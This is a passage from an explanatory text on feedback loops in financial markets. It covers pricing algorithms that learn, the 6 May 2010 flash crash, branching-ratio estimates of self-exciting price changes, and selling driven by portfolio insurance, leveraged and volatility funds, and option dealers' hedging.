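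In one example, both firms earn 8 at the high price and lose 1 at the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Switching to the low price therefore gains a firm 1 if its rival charges the high price, but 2 if its rival has switched. As a result, a firm that learns quickly also makes its rival switch faster, and the period of high prices ends sooner. If the rival's learning speed is 1, a firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. Under other payoffs of this type, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium. But if switching to the low price gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, each firm wants to learn as fast as possible.

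In Deng and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, Q-learning sellers with higher learning rates consistently earned more than slower rivals. The best learning rate evidently depends on the market and the learning method. Xu and Zhao find that when sellers weigh future profits heavily, raising the learning rate first shortens the time prices take to reach the competitive level, then lengthens it, then shortens it again. An owner therefore cannot count on either faster or slower learning to stabilize a market.

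### From simulated sellers to real ones

A simulated seller can try millions of prices quickly, while a real seller has to wait for customers to respond to each one. The table shows how long the same training would take a seller that changes its price every hour.

| Study | Available prices | Rounds | Time at one round an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 15 | about 1 million | 114 years |
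| Wang and Ye | 11 | up to 1 billion | up to 114,000 years |
| Frick | any within a range | 50,000 | nearly 6 years |

A repricer that acts every 15 minutes could complete Frick's training in about 17 months, but only if enough customers buy in each interval to show which price is better. How agents behave during training may therefore matter more to real buyers than the rules they eventually settle on.

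The set of prices sellers can choose from also affects the outcome. Klein's sellers cycled more as he added prices, whereas Frick's could choose any price within a range and did not cycle. Frick's sellers also moved simultaneously and used a different learning method, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the result. Either way, a simulation with 11 or 15 prices is weak evidence about sellers who can change a price by a cent.

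Most of these simulations keep demand, costs and the number of sellers fixed. Wang and Ye let demand switch at random between two levels, but the levels and their probabilities never change. Over the years that training would take in practice, products go out of fashion and competitors enter and leave the market. The guarantee for a single Q-learning agent would then no longer hold, even if none of its rivals were learning.

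Researchers can also reach opposite results with the same popular method, proximal policy optimisation. Deng and colleagues found that it generally led to prices close to the competitive level. Frick found that it raised profits more than 80% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level within about 5,000 rounds. The sellers in Frick's study charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so those prices would last only until a rival learnt to undercut them.

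Bichler and colleagues see no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning, which adapts slowly and needs a great deal of data, but Deng and colleagues cite large field experiments with more advanced reinforcement learning at the online retailer Alibaba. The simulations show that independent agents can cycle without any programming error, and they identify causes that an engineer could look for in a real system, such as outdated values and synchronised experiments. They can't be used to estimate how many real markets cycle for these reasons.

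A firm can avoid some of the uncertainty by training an agent in advance and then switching off learning. This fixes the agent's reaction rule, so the stability tests for fixed rules apply again. But the agent will face rivals that were not part of its training. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which agents that had learnt to keep prices high together stopped doing so when moved from the training environment to a different market.

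## How selling programs and withdrawing market makers produce flash crashes

A flash crash is a sudden, large price move that mostly reverses within minutes. Programs that do not learn can produce one. In the best-known case, the US crash of 6 May 2010, the largest seller used a program with one fixed rule.

The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates US share markets, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), studied the same afternoon using a record of every trade in the futures market where the fall began. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the 2017 study.

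### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, and was then worth about $55,000. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day, prices were unusually volatile, and liquidity was thinning.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. The official report does not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled.

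High-speed traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Arbitrageurs, who buy an asset in one market and sell a nearly identical one at a higher price in another, also bought E-minis. They sold shares in S&P 500 companies or in SPY, a fund that tracks the index, which passed the selling pressure on to the share market.

These buyers did not buy as fast as the program sold. High-speed traders began to buy contracts and quickly resell them to each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes up to that point.

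By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. An auction then set a new starting price, and trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

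Many individual shares and funds kept falling because there were few buyers for retail customers' stop-loss orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a penny because the only buy orders left were stub quotes, placeholders that dealers had set far from the market price and never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

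The selling program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. It followed the same rule throughout, and it probably sold faster while prices rose than while they fell, because overall trading peaked just after the pause. Heavy selling alone therefore does not explain the crash. The number of waiting buyers also mattered, and it was much larger during the recovery.

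### The volume loop

A rule to sell a fixed share of trading volume is meant to keep a large order from dominating the market. It works if the volume comes from other investors' independent decisions. On 6 May, much of the volume came from intermediaries reselling contracts, including those the program had just sold. The program sold more because volume had risen, and its sales raised volume again. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified this loop as soon as the official report appeared.

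Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program first sells 9% of that, or 900. If each contract it sells changes hands six times before someone keeps it, those 900 sales add 5,400 to volume. Total volume is then 15,400, so the program sells 1,386, which raises the next total to 18,316. Volume levels off at about 21,740 contracts a minute, of which the program sells 1,957, more than twice its initial rate. If the first buyer of each contract had kept it, the program would have settled at 989 a minute.

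The loop gain is the program's target share multiplied by the number of times each contract changes hands, here 0.09 × 6 = 0.54. At a 9% target, the gain would exceed 1 and the loop would run away only if each contract changed hands more than about 11 times within the following minute.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, published E-mini volumes for each five-minute period. The last column shows how many contracts per minute a seller would sell if its sales were exactly 9% of that volume.

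| New York time | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of volume, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 205,188 | 3,693 |
| 2:55 to 3:00 | 112,800 | 2,030 |

The whole order would have taken 56 minutes at the pace of the first five minutes, and 17 minutes at the pace just before the pause. At the average volume of the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts a minute, selling it under the same rule would have taken well over two hours.

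These figures also allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Between 2:32 and 2:45, about 260,000 more contracts changed hands than if volume had stayed at its initial pace. If all of these trades were resales of the program's 35,000 contracts, each contract changed hands about 7.5 times, which gives a loop gain of about 0.67. The true figure was probably lower, since frightened investors were also trading. The volume loop made the sale much faster but was probably not explosive on its own.

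A cap on contracts sold per minute would have broken this loop. A price limit would also have stopped the sale once the market fell far enough.

### The liquidity loop

Market makers lose money if the price falls before they can resell what they have bought. When prices move twice as far in a minute, a market maker can keep its possible loss the same by holding half as many contracts, so it offers to buy fewer. With fewer buy orders waiting, each sale pushes the price down further, and the larger moves make market makers cut their offers again.

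To see how this loop builds, suppose that when the price typically moves one point a minute, it takes 2,000 contracts to push it down by a point. When the typical move doubles, market makers halve their orders, so 1,000 contracts are enough. News moves the price by half a point a minute. If m is the typical move in one minute and a program sells 900 contracts a minute, the next move is:

0.5 + (900/2,000) × m

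The loop gain is 0.45, and the typical move settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or 0.91 points.

If the volume loop from the earlier example raises the program's sales to 1,957 a minute, the gain of the liquidity loop becomes 0.978. The typical move then rises toward about 23 points, passing five points within ten minutes. Either loop alone would settle in this example, but the volume loop raises the gain of the liquidity loop almost to 1.

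Kirilenko and colleagues' data show that the market makers could hold very little. They classified more than 15,000 trading accounts by how much each traded and how much its holdings changed over the three days before the crash. Sixteen high-speed traders accounted for about a third of all volume, and the slower market makers, who numbered about 190 on a typical day, accounted for another tenth.

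Over all four days, the two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. While prices fell on 6 May, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought, which is close to the 35,000 that the program sold. Without the program, other long-term investors might have bought about as many contracts as they sold, although some of them would have acted differently if prices had not been falling.

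The pause stopped both loops. With no trades, the selling program had no new volume to follow, market makers saw no new price moves to frighten them, and buyers had time to put orders back in the book. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the rally that followed. The timing supports this claim, since prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, though the exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard. The buy orders left at 2:45:28, for 1,050 contracts, would have lasted about 14 seconds at the pace the program was probably selling.

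### The dispute over high-speed traders

CME Group wrote that its markets had functioned properly on 6 May, and reported that 5.7 million June E-mini contracts had changed hands that day. The fund's order was only 1.3% of this total, but most of the volume came from traders who sold again soon after buying. The order's size relative to the number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep is therefore more relevant to whether it could make the price crash.

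The role of high-speed traders is harder to settle, and successive versions of the same study describe it differently. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that high-speed traders had contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the version published in 2017, they concluded more cautiously that high-speed traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

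To test whether trading behavior changed during the crash, the researchers measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second. Slower market makers normally bought as the price fell, which cushions the fall. That relationship changed significantly during the crash, as one would expect if they were reluctant to take on more risk. High-speed traders normally bought in the same second as the price rose and sold as it fell, and this pattern stayed much the same during the crash.

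High-speed traders also tended to take the last orders at a price before it changed. On the three earlier days, they accounted for about 34% of all immediate sales at the best buy price, but about 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that price dropped. So slower market makers who had not yet withdrawn their offers to buy bought just before the price fell.

Traders can make a crash worse without changing how they trade, because the same sales move the price further when the order book is nearly empty. Shortly before the pause, high-speed traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped significantly at the same time. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that these sales caused the drop, since prices and holdings influence each other within a second. But 2,000 contracts was a large amount to sell into a book that soon held only 1,050 buy orders.

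### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked at the links between markets instead. US shares trade on many venues, and the prices of the E-mini, SPY and the shares all depend on the same companies. When a large seller pushes the price down in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and resell elsewhere. Menkveld (2017) explains that this connects the seller to buyers in every market. If arbitrage breaks down, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market.

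Suppose selling 1,000 contracts in an isolated futures market lowers the price by one point, and the linked share markets can absorb the equivalent of 3,000 contracts per point. When arbitrage works, selling 4,000 futures contracts lowers prices by one point in all of these markets. If arbitrage breaks down, the same sale lowers the futures price by four points and leaves share prices unchanged. The breakdown therefore raises price impact, and with it the loop gain, in the market where the selling takes place.

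Menkveld and Yueshen judged the strength of arbitrage by how far prices for the same asset differed across venues. They said in INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school publication, that prices stopped matching just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

The published paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, presents evidence that broken arbitrage between markets caused the crash, but calls that evidence "suggestive". Prices diverged across markets before they fell, which supports this explanation but does not prove it. Rising volatility could have caused both the divergence, by making traders hesitate to rely on quotes that might be out of date, and the later fall.

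Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs absorbed most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers, so arbitrage must have worked for part of the decline. The official report found that there were too few arbitrageurs by the time the hot-potato trading began. These findings are consistent if arbitrageurs bought heavily at first and then stopped, perhaps because they had reached their limits or no longer trusted the prices.

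Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied the whole order book at one-millisecond intervals. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports their warning that nobody can rerun the day of the crash and that researchers cannot see the rules the trading programs followed. They still found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation that a large sale was carried out disruptively in an already fragile market. The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in the US in 2016 to spoofing (placing orders he meant to cancel), but they thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

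These explanations mostly describe different parts of the same process. The fund's sale first pushed prices down, and its volume rule increased that pressure. Weak arbitrage and the withdrawal of market makers made each sale lower prices further, and high-speed traders probably sped up the last part of the fall. The evidence cannot show how much of the 5% drop came from each cause, because the strength of each depended on the others.

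### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices rose sharply and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Five US agencies published a joint staff report on the episode in 2015. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped 0.16 percentage points and rebounded without clear news. Trading volume was very high, but the number of waiting orders had already fallen sharply. High-speed firms kept trading but offered smaller amounts, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices.

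Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight London time on 7 October 2016, then quickly regained much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found no single cause in its 2017 report. It pointed to the hour, when few dealers are active, and to automatic selling by traders who were hedging options or had placed stop-loss orders. CME also paused trading in its currency futures during the fall. The pause seems to have made the fall worse, because some dealers who used the futures price as a guide stopped quoting in the main currency market.

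The liquidity loop appears in all three events, whether prices first fell or rose. Only the 2010 event is known to have involved a seller that tied its orders to trading volume. The volume loop is therefore just one way to put a market under pressure, and other traders can do the same. The sterling case shows that a pause works best when it covers every market from which traders take their prices. In 2010, a five-second pause in the E-mini helped futures recover, but individual shares kept falling.

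### Measuring how often one price change triggers another

Researchers rarely know the rules of the programs in a market, so they cannot calculate a loop gain directly, but they can look for feedback in the timing of price changes. Changes that trigger each other should arrive in bursts, whereas changes caused only by unrelated news would arrive at random.

A Hawkes process is a model of such bursts, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Every event temporarily raises the chance of more events:

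λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and μ is the background rate due to outside causes. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The function h gives the extra rate due to each earlier event, which normally fades as time passes since that event.

The area under h is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. An outside event leads to 1/(1 − n) events on average, including itself. This is the formula for the amplification factor with n in place of g, so the total again has no limit once n reaches 1. If n is 0.75, the total is four events, three of which are aftershocks. In general, n is also the share of all events that the market generates itself.

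Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to about 24 million changes in the midpoint price of the E-mini between 1998 and August 2010. They estimated n separately in periods of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. On average, n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to about 0.6 by 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. On these estimates, an outside event led to about 1.4 price changes in total until mid-2000 and between 3.3 and 5 from 2007.

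The increase coincided with the growth of high-speed trading. To test whether busier markets alone explained the increase, Filimonov and Sornette moved each day's price changes to random times while keeping their number the same, and the high values of n disappeared.

They also compared 6 May with 27 April 2010, when share prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek debt. The fall and the trading volume were similar on both days, but n stayed in its normal range on 27 April. On 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, which raises the total number of price changes per outside event from about 3.6 to 20. This supports the view that outside news drove the April fall and the market's own reactions drove much of the May fall.

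Filimonov and Sornette hoped to use n to warn of crashes. On 6 May it was already above its 95th percentile at about 2:30, when the rate of trading still looked much like that of 27 April. But about one reading in 20 is above the 95th percentile by definition, so with a new estimate every five minutes, an ordinary trading day would produce about four such warnings. Two days are too few to show whether real warnings can be distinguished from these false ones.

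The branching ratio also differs from the loop gain for prices, because the model counts every change in the midpoint equally, whatever its size or direction. A value near 1 means that price changes trigger each other, but they may not push the price in the same direction. For example, n can be high when the price moves up and down by a cent in rapid bursts with no net change, and low when the price falls steadily in a few large steps.

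### Whether markets are always close to the critical point

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud argued that the rise in n came from the way it had been measured. They analysed the same futures contract and found that the influence of a price change fades so slowly that a weak effect can last for days. Once they included these late effects, n was close to 1 in every year from 1998 to 2011. On this view, automation made price changes trigger each other faster but not more often.

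Filimonov and Sornette had acknowledged part of the problem. In each ten-minute period, their model treats price changes triggered in earlier periods as external, so their estimates of n were probably too low. If trading speeds up and more of the triggered changes arrive within ten minutes, the estimate rises even when the true n stays the same.

Hardiman and Bouchaud proposed a simpler estimate in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014). It requires only the number of events in each of many equal periods:

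n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If events are independent and the background rate is constant, the variance of these counts equals their mean, so n is zero. Bursts raise the variance, which raises n. With a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,500, n is 1 − √(100/2,500), or 0.8. This method reproduced Filimonov and Sornette's results, and Hardiman and Bouchaud concluded that any such measure must account for the length of the periods.

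In their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette argued that long periods cause an error in the opposite direction. The background rate changes during the day because markets are busier near the open and close, and the model can misclassify these changes as aftershocks.

The simple estimate shows how large this error can be. Suppose no event triggers any other, but the expected count is 80 in half the periods and 120 in the rest. The mean is 100 and the variance is 500, of which 100 comes from chance and 400 from the changing background. The formula gives an n of about 0.55, although the true value is zero.

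Later estimates allow the background rate to vary. In 2021, Alexander Wehrli, Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette used this approach for E-mini and euro-dollar trading and found that n was usually well below 1 and depended little on the length of the period. Their result favours Sornette's side of the dispute, though he co-wrote both papers, and it still depends on how flexible a background the researchers allow. If the background is too rigid, reactions to news are misclassified as aftershocks, and if it is too flexible, the reverse happens.

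## Funds and hedgers whose rules make them sell as prices fall

The large seller of 6 May 2010 followed a rule based on trading volume. Other funds and dealers follow rules based on price, and have to sell after a fall whatever they think the shares are worth. The four most important of these rules are portfolio insurance, the daily rebalancing of leveraged funds, the hedging of options, and volatility targeting. They differ in how much trading they require, what time of day it happens, and whether it always goes in the direction of the price move.

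### Portfolio insurance

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. A fund that owns shares can limit its losses by buying a put on them. Portfolio insurance copies a put by trading index futures, so the fund doesn't need anyone to sell it the option.

Suppose a share costs $100 and its price moves up or down by $10 in each of two periods. A fund that owns one share wants the protection of a put with a strike of $100. It starts by selling futures on half a share. If the price falls to $90, the fund has lost $10 on the share and gained $5 on the futures. It now sells futures on the other half, and will end with $95 whatever happens next. If the price rises to $110 instead, the fund has $105 and buys its futures back. It then ends with $115 if the price reaches $120, or $95 if the price returns to $100. The fund would have had the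 same results if it had paid $5 for a real put.

The fund sells after each fall until it has hedged all its shares. How much it sells depends on how far the price is from the strike and how long the protection has left. It can trade at any time of day, whenever the price has moved far enough.

A copied put also depends on the fund being able to trade at every step, so its protection is weakest in a crash. If the price drops straight from $100 to $80, the fund can't sell futures on the second half in time and is left with $90 instead of $95.

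### October 1987

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, blamed the crash on selling by institutions with portfolio insurance and by a few mutual funds, which encouraged a small number of aggressive pension and endowment funds to sell too (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1988). According to a later Los Angeles Times article, the task force concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash more severe both directly and indirectly.

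The indirect effect is plausible because the insurers had fallen far behind on their selling, and anyone who guessed this had a good reason to sell before they caught up. According to the Brady report, the insurers' models required at least $12 billion of sales by the close on Friday 16 October, but they had sold less than $4 billion.

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, pointed out that traditional models could not explain how a relatively small amount of selling caused such a large drop in price. In their model, investors treat the price as a clue to what other investors know. When portfolio insurers push the price down and nobody can tell that they are the sellers, some investors suspect bad news and buy less than they otherwise would.

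A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose investors buy $2 billion of shares for every 1% fall if they know that the sellers are following a formula, but only $0.5 billion if they suspect bad news. Insurers sell $0.4 billion for every 1% fall. Somebody then sells $1 billion for an unrelated reason, and the price falls until buying matches all the selling:

Known hedging: 1/(2 − 0.4) = 0.63%

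Hidden hedging: 1/(0.5 − 0.4) = 10%

The insurers follow the same rule in both cases, but the loop gain is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If they sold slightly more than $0.5 billion for each 1% fall in price over some range of prices, buying could not catch up with selling anywhere in that range. The price would jump down to a level at which the insurers had nearly finished selling. This is how Gennotte and Leland's model produces a crash with relatively little hedging. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite it as a case where markets are fragile because traders don't know how much the insurers are trading.

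The model shows that hidden hedging could have caused such a crash, but does not measure how much of the 1987 fall it caused. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) still saw no compelling quantitative explanation for how seemingly small sales had led to such large falls, and proposed one.

### Leveraged and inverse funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange. A leveraged ETF promises a multiple, such as two or three, of the daily return on an index or a single share. An inverse ETF promises a negative multiple, so it gains when the index or share falls. Both have to adjust their positions every day to keep these promises.

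Cheng and Madhavan (2009), in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds*, derived the size of the adjustment. Let A be the fund's assets at the previous close, L its multiple and r the day's return on the index:

Exposure after the move = L × A × (1 + r)

Assets after the move = A × (1 + L × r)

Exposure needed for the next day = L × A × (1 + L × r)

Trade = needed − actual = A × L × (L − 1) × r

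The fund must buy if the result is positive and sell if it is negative. For example, a triple-leveraged fund with $10 billion of assets has $30 billion of exposure. If the index falls by 1%, the exposure shrinks to $29.7 billion and the assets to $9.7 billion. The fund needs exposure of three times its assets, or $29.1 billion, so it sells $0.6 billion.

If selling $1 billion lowers the index by 0.5%, the fund's $600 million sale after a 1% fall lowers it by another 0.3%. The loop gain is therefore 0.3 and the amplification factor is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, so the 1% fall becomes 1.43% by the close. The loop gain would reach 1 if the fund held about $33 billion. Cheng and Madhavan's model has the same limit of 1, beyond which no equilibrium price exists.

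Inverse funds add to these trades. An inverse fund makes money when the index falls, so it has more assets and must sell to increase its bet against the index. The table shows the trades of four funds, each with $100 of assets, after a 10% fall. A minus sign means a bet against the index.

| Multiple | Exposure before | Assets after | Exposure after | Exposure needed | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
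| 3 | $300 | $70 | $270 | $210 | sells $60 |
| 2 | $200 | $80 | $180 | $160 | sells $20 |
| −1 | −$100 | $110 | −$90 | −$110 | sells $20 |
| −2 | −$200 | $120 | −$180 | −$240 | sells $60 |

An inverse fund therefore trades as much as a leveraged fund with a multiple one step higher. After a rise, all four buy.

The trade depends on the return for the whole day, so the funds make it as close to the end of trading as they can. Many hold swaps, contracts in which a bank agrees to pay them the return on the index. The bank then has to hedge, which Cheng and Madhavan expect it to do before the market closes.

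A 1% move in US shares in early 2009 would have made the funds trade an estimated $787 million, about 17% of all orders at the closing price. A 5% move would have raised their share to about half. In data from 2006 to April 2009, each $1 billion of rebalancing was associated with an extra 0.54% move in the S&P 500 during the last hour of trading, after allowing for the day's return. This estimate is uncertain because the funds grew rapidly during the financial crisis, when late trading may have become more volatile for other reasons.

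The flows have grown since. In *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?*, Tuzun (2013) put them at $1.04 billion for a 1% move. Oakland (2023), on the Bank of England's staff blog, calculated that leveraged and inverse funds had to sell just over $20 billion of US shares on 13 September 2022, when the S&P 500 fell by 4.3% and the Nasdaq 100 by 5.2%. That was between $4 billion and $5 billion for each 1% fall. The total was equivalent to more than 100,000 E-mini contracts, compared with the 75,000 that the fund in the 2010 flash crash set out to sell.

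The bank Nomura estimated the sales at $15.5 billion. The gap between the estimates shows that the size of such sales is somewhat uncertain even when the formula is known. Oakland and Nomura agreed that the sales had probably made the fall worse. The sales did not cause a crash, however, and $20 billion was only 3.8% of the value of S&P 500 shares traded that day.

### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

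The VIX is an index of how much share prices are likely to move over the next month, calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. Investors can bet on it through VIX futures, or through funds that hold those futures. Some of these funds promise twice the daily change in the futures' price, and others promise the opposite of that change.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reconstructed what happened to exchange-traded volatility products in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). Four of these products had about $4 billion of assets at the end of 2017. On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash. A BIS model showed that expected volatility had risen far less than the VIX.

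Such small funds could matter because the formula can require them to make trades that are large relative to their assets. Multiples of 2 and −1 both give L × (L − 1) = 2, so each fund must buy futures worth twice its assets times the day's return. Share indices rarely move by more than a few percent in a day, but VIX futures can move by half or more. If all $4 billion had been in funds with these two multiples, a 50% rise in the futures would have required them to buy $4 billion of futures.

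Other traders could work this out too, because the VIX had been rising since the previous trading day and the funds would rebalance just before 4:15 p.m., when they published their values. At around 3:30, traders apparently began to bid up the futures. The higher price increased the amount the funds had to buy. At 4:08, 115,862 contracts, roughly a quarter of the whole market, changed hands within one minute at very high prices. That figure includes everyone's trades, not only the funds' purchases.

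One of the inverse products, XIV, lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it, as the terms allowed after a loss of 80%. The CFA Institute, summarising a 2021 study by Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen, puts the one-day loss of such products above 90%. If an inverse fund with $1 billion loses 84% because the futures have risen by 84%, it has $160 million left and a bet of $1.84 billion against the futures. To reduce the bet to $160 million, it must buy $1.68 billion of futures at the high price.

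The loop also pushed share prices down further, because dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds protected themselves by selling E-minis. But the turbulence did not spread much beyond shares. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, noted that measures of volatility for interest rates and currencies moved much less than the VIX, and Antoshin, Cortes and colleagues (2018), in *Volatility Strikes Back*, described the episode as confined to equity markets.

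Central Bank News (2018) reported that Claudio Borio of the BIS compared the day's events to the role of portfolio insurance in 1987. The two loops are similar, but in 2018 traders knew about the selling programs. Gennotte and Leland's explanation depends on hidden trades, so it does not fit a day when traders could anticipate the purchases and traded ahead of them.

### Single-stock funds in Korea

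Leveraged funds on a single share came to Europe in 2018 and the United States in 2022. South Korea allowed them in 2026, and 16 funds tied to the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix started trading on 27 May. The two companies made up about 52% of the value of the Kospi, the main Korean share index, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *A familiar Wall Street fund structure rattles Korean markets* (2026).

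The Tribune's *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny for amplifying Korea market swings* (2026) reported that the funds' combined assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won, or about $12 billion. The funds aimed for twice the daily return, so a 10% fall in both shares at that peak would have required them to sell about 3.5 trillion won of exposure in a day.

Turnover was also unusually high. The Korea Herald's *Leveraged chip ETFs test Korea's market structure* (2026) reported that trading in the SK hynix funds had reached 65% of trading in the share itself on some days, compared with 5% to 8% for a large US fund that doubles the return on Tesla. These ratios do not measure the funds' pressure on the share price, because a fund need not trade when one investor sells fund shares to another.

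The Kospi gained 87% in 2026 before falling 34% from its peak. By July, Korea had activated its sidecar, a temporary trading curb, 18 times in the almost five months of that year before the funds began and 17 times in the about two months after, so the pace more than doubled. But the funds arrived just before the rally in AI-related shares reversed, and prices would have become more volatile without them too. Lee Hyo-seob of the Korea Capital Market Institute argued that the funds magnify volatility but do not create it. A loop gain between 0 and 1 would have the same effect.

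The Bank of Korea warned about the funds on 5 July (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*). Later that month, regulators banned promotional events and advised against new launches (The Standard, 2026, *What are leveraged ETFs and how are they driving the AI rally?*). These measures limit how fast the funds can grow, but existing funds still have to rebalance.

Korean critics also point to the funds' structure. The funds hold shares and futures, whereas a similar fund in Hong Kong, with $6.6 billion tied to SK hynix, can use swaps. Switching to swaps would probably help less than it seems. Cheng and Madhavan argue that swaps have the same economic effect, because the bank on the other side has to buy or sell to hedge itself. A bank can trade less if other clients hold opposite positions, but it will find few such clients when investors all bet on the same two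 shares.

### Option dealers

When a fund buys a put from a dealer instead of copying one through its own trading, the dealer loses money if the price falls and usually hedges by trading the shares. This hedging enlarges price moves if dealers have mostly sold options, and damps them if dealers have mostly bought options.

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. An option's delta is the change in its value when the share price rises by $1, and its gamma is the change in delta. Suppose a dealer has sold calls on 1 million shares with a delta of 0.50 and a gamma of 0.05. The dealer holds 500,000 shares so gains on the shares offset losses on the calls. If the price rises by $1, delta becomes 0.55 and the dealer buys 50,000 more shares. If the price falls by $1, delta becomes 0.45 and the dealer sells 50,000. The dealer has negative gamma, which means hedging requires trading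 in the same direction as the price.

A dealer who has bought the same calls does the opposite. The dealer hedges by shorting 500,000 shares, then sells another 50,000 when the price rises and buys 50,000 back when it falls.

If selling 200,000 shares lowers the price by $1, the loop gain is 0.25 for the dealer who sold the calls and −0.25 for the one who bought them. The first dealer's hedging turns an initial $1 price move into $1.33, and the second's reduces it to 80 cents. The same calculation works for puts, which gain value as the price falls. Dealers who sold either type of option have negative gamma.

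Unlike leveraged funds, dealers can choose when to hedge. They may trade immediately after a large move or wait until late in the day, when it is easier to trade large amounts.

Options that expire on the same day make the loop more sensitive. Suppose a share priced at $100 typically moves by $1 a day. Under standard pricing assumptions, an option with a strike of $100 has a gamma of about 0.40 with one day left, compared with 0.09 with a month left. A dealer therefore needs to trade more than four times as many shares after a small move. But gamma quickly falls towards zero as the price moves well away from the strike, and so does the need to hedge. Heavy trading in same-day options isn't evidence of whether they stabilise the market, because the volume is the same whether dealers bought or sold them.

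### Evidence on hedging by dealers

In *Gamma Fragility* (2021), Andrea Barbon and Andrea Buraschi estimated dealers' gamma for each share. Their sample covered the 300 shares and indices with the most valuable outstanding options between 1996 and 2017, according to a press report that SpotGamma reposted. Share prices tended to keep moving in the same direction during the day when dealers had negative gamma, and to reverse when dealers had positive gamma. The effect was strongest for the least liquid shares, as one would expect if price impact is part of the loop gain. Gamma was also related to the frequency and size of flash crashes.

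Anderegg, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Quantification of feedback effects in FX options markets*, found a similar effect in currency markets. Hedging raised volatility more for the dollar against the yen than for the euro against the dollar, and they suggest that the dollar-yen pair's lower liquidity can explain the difference.

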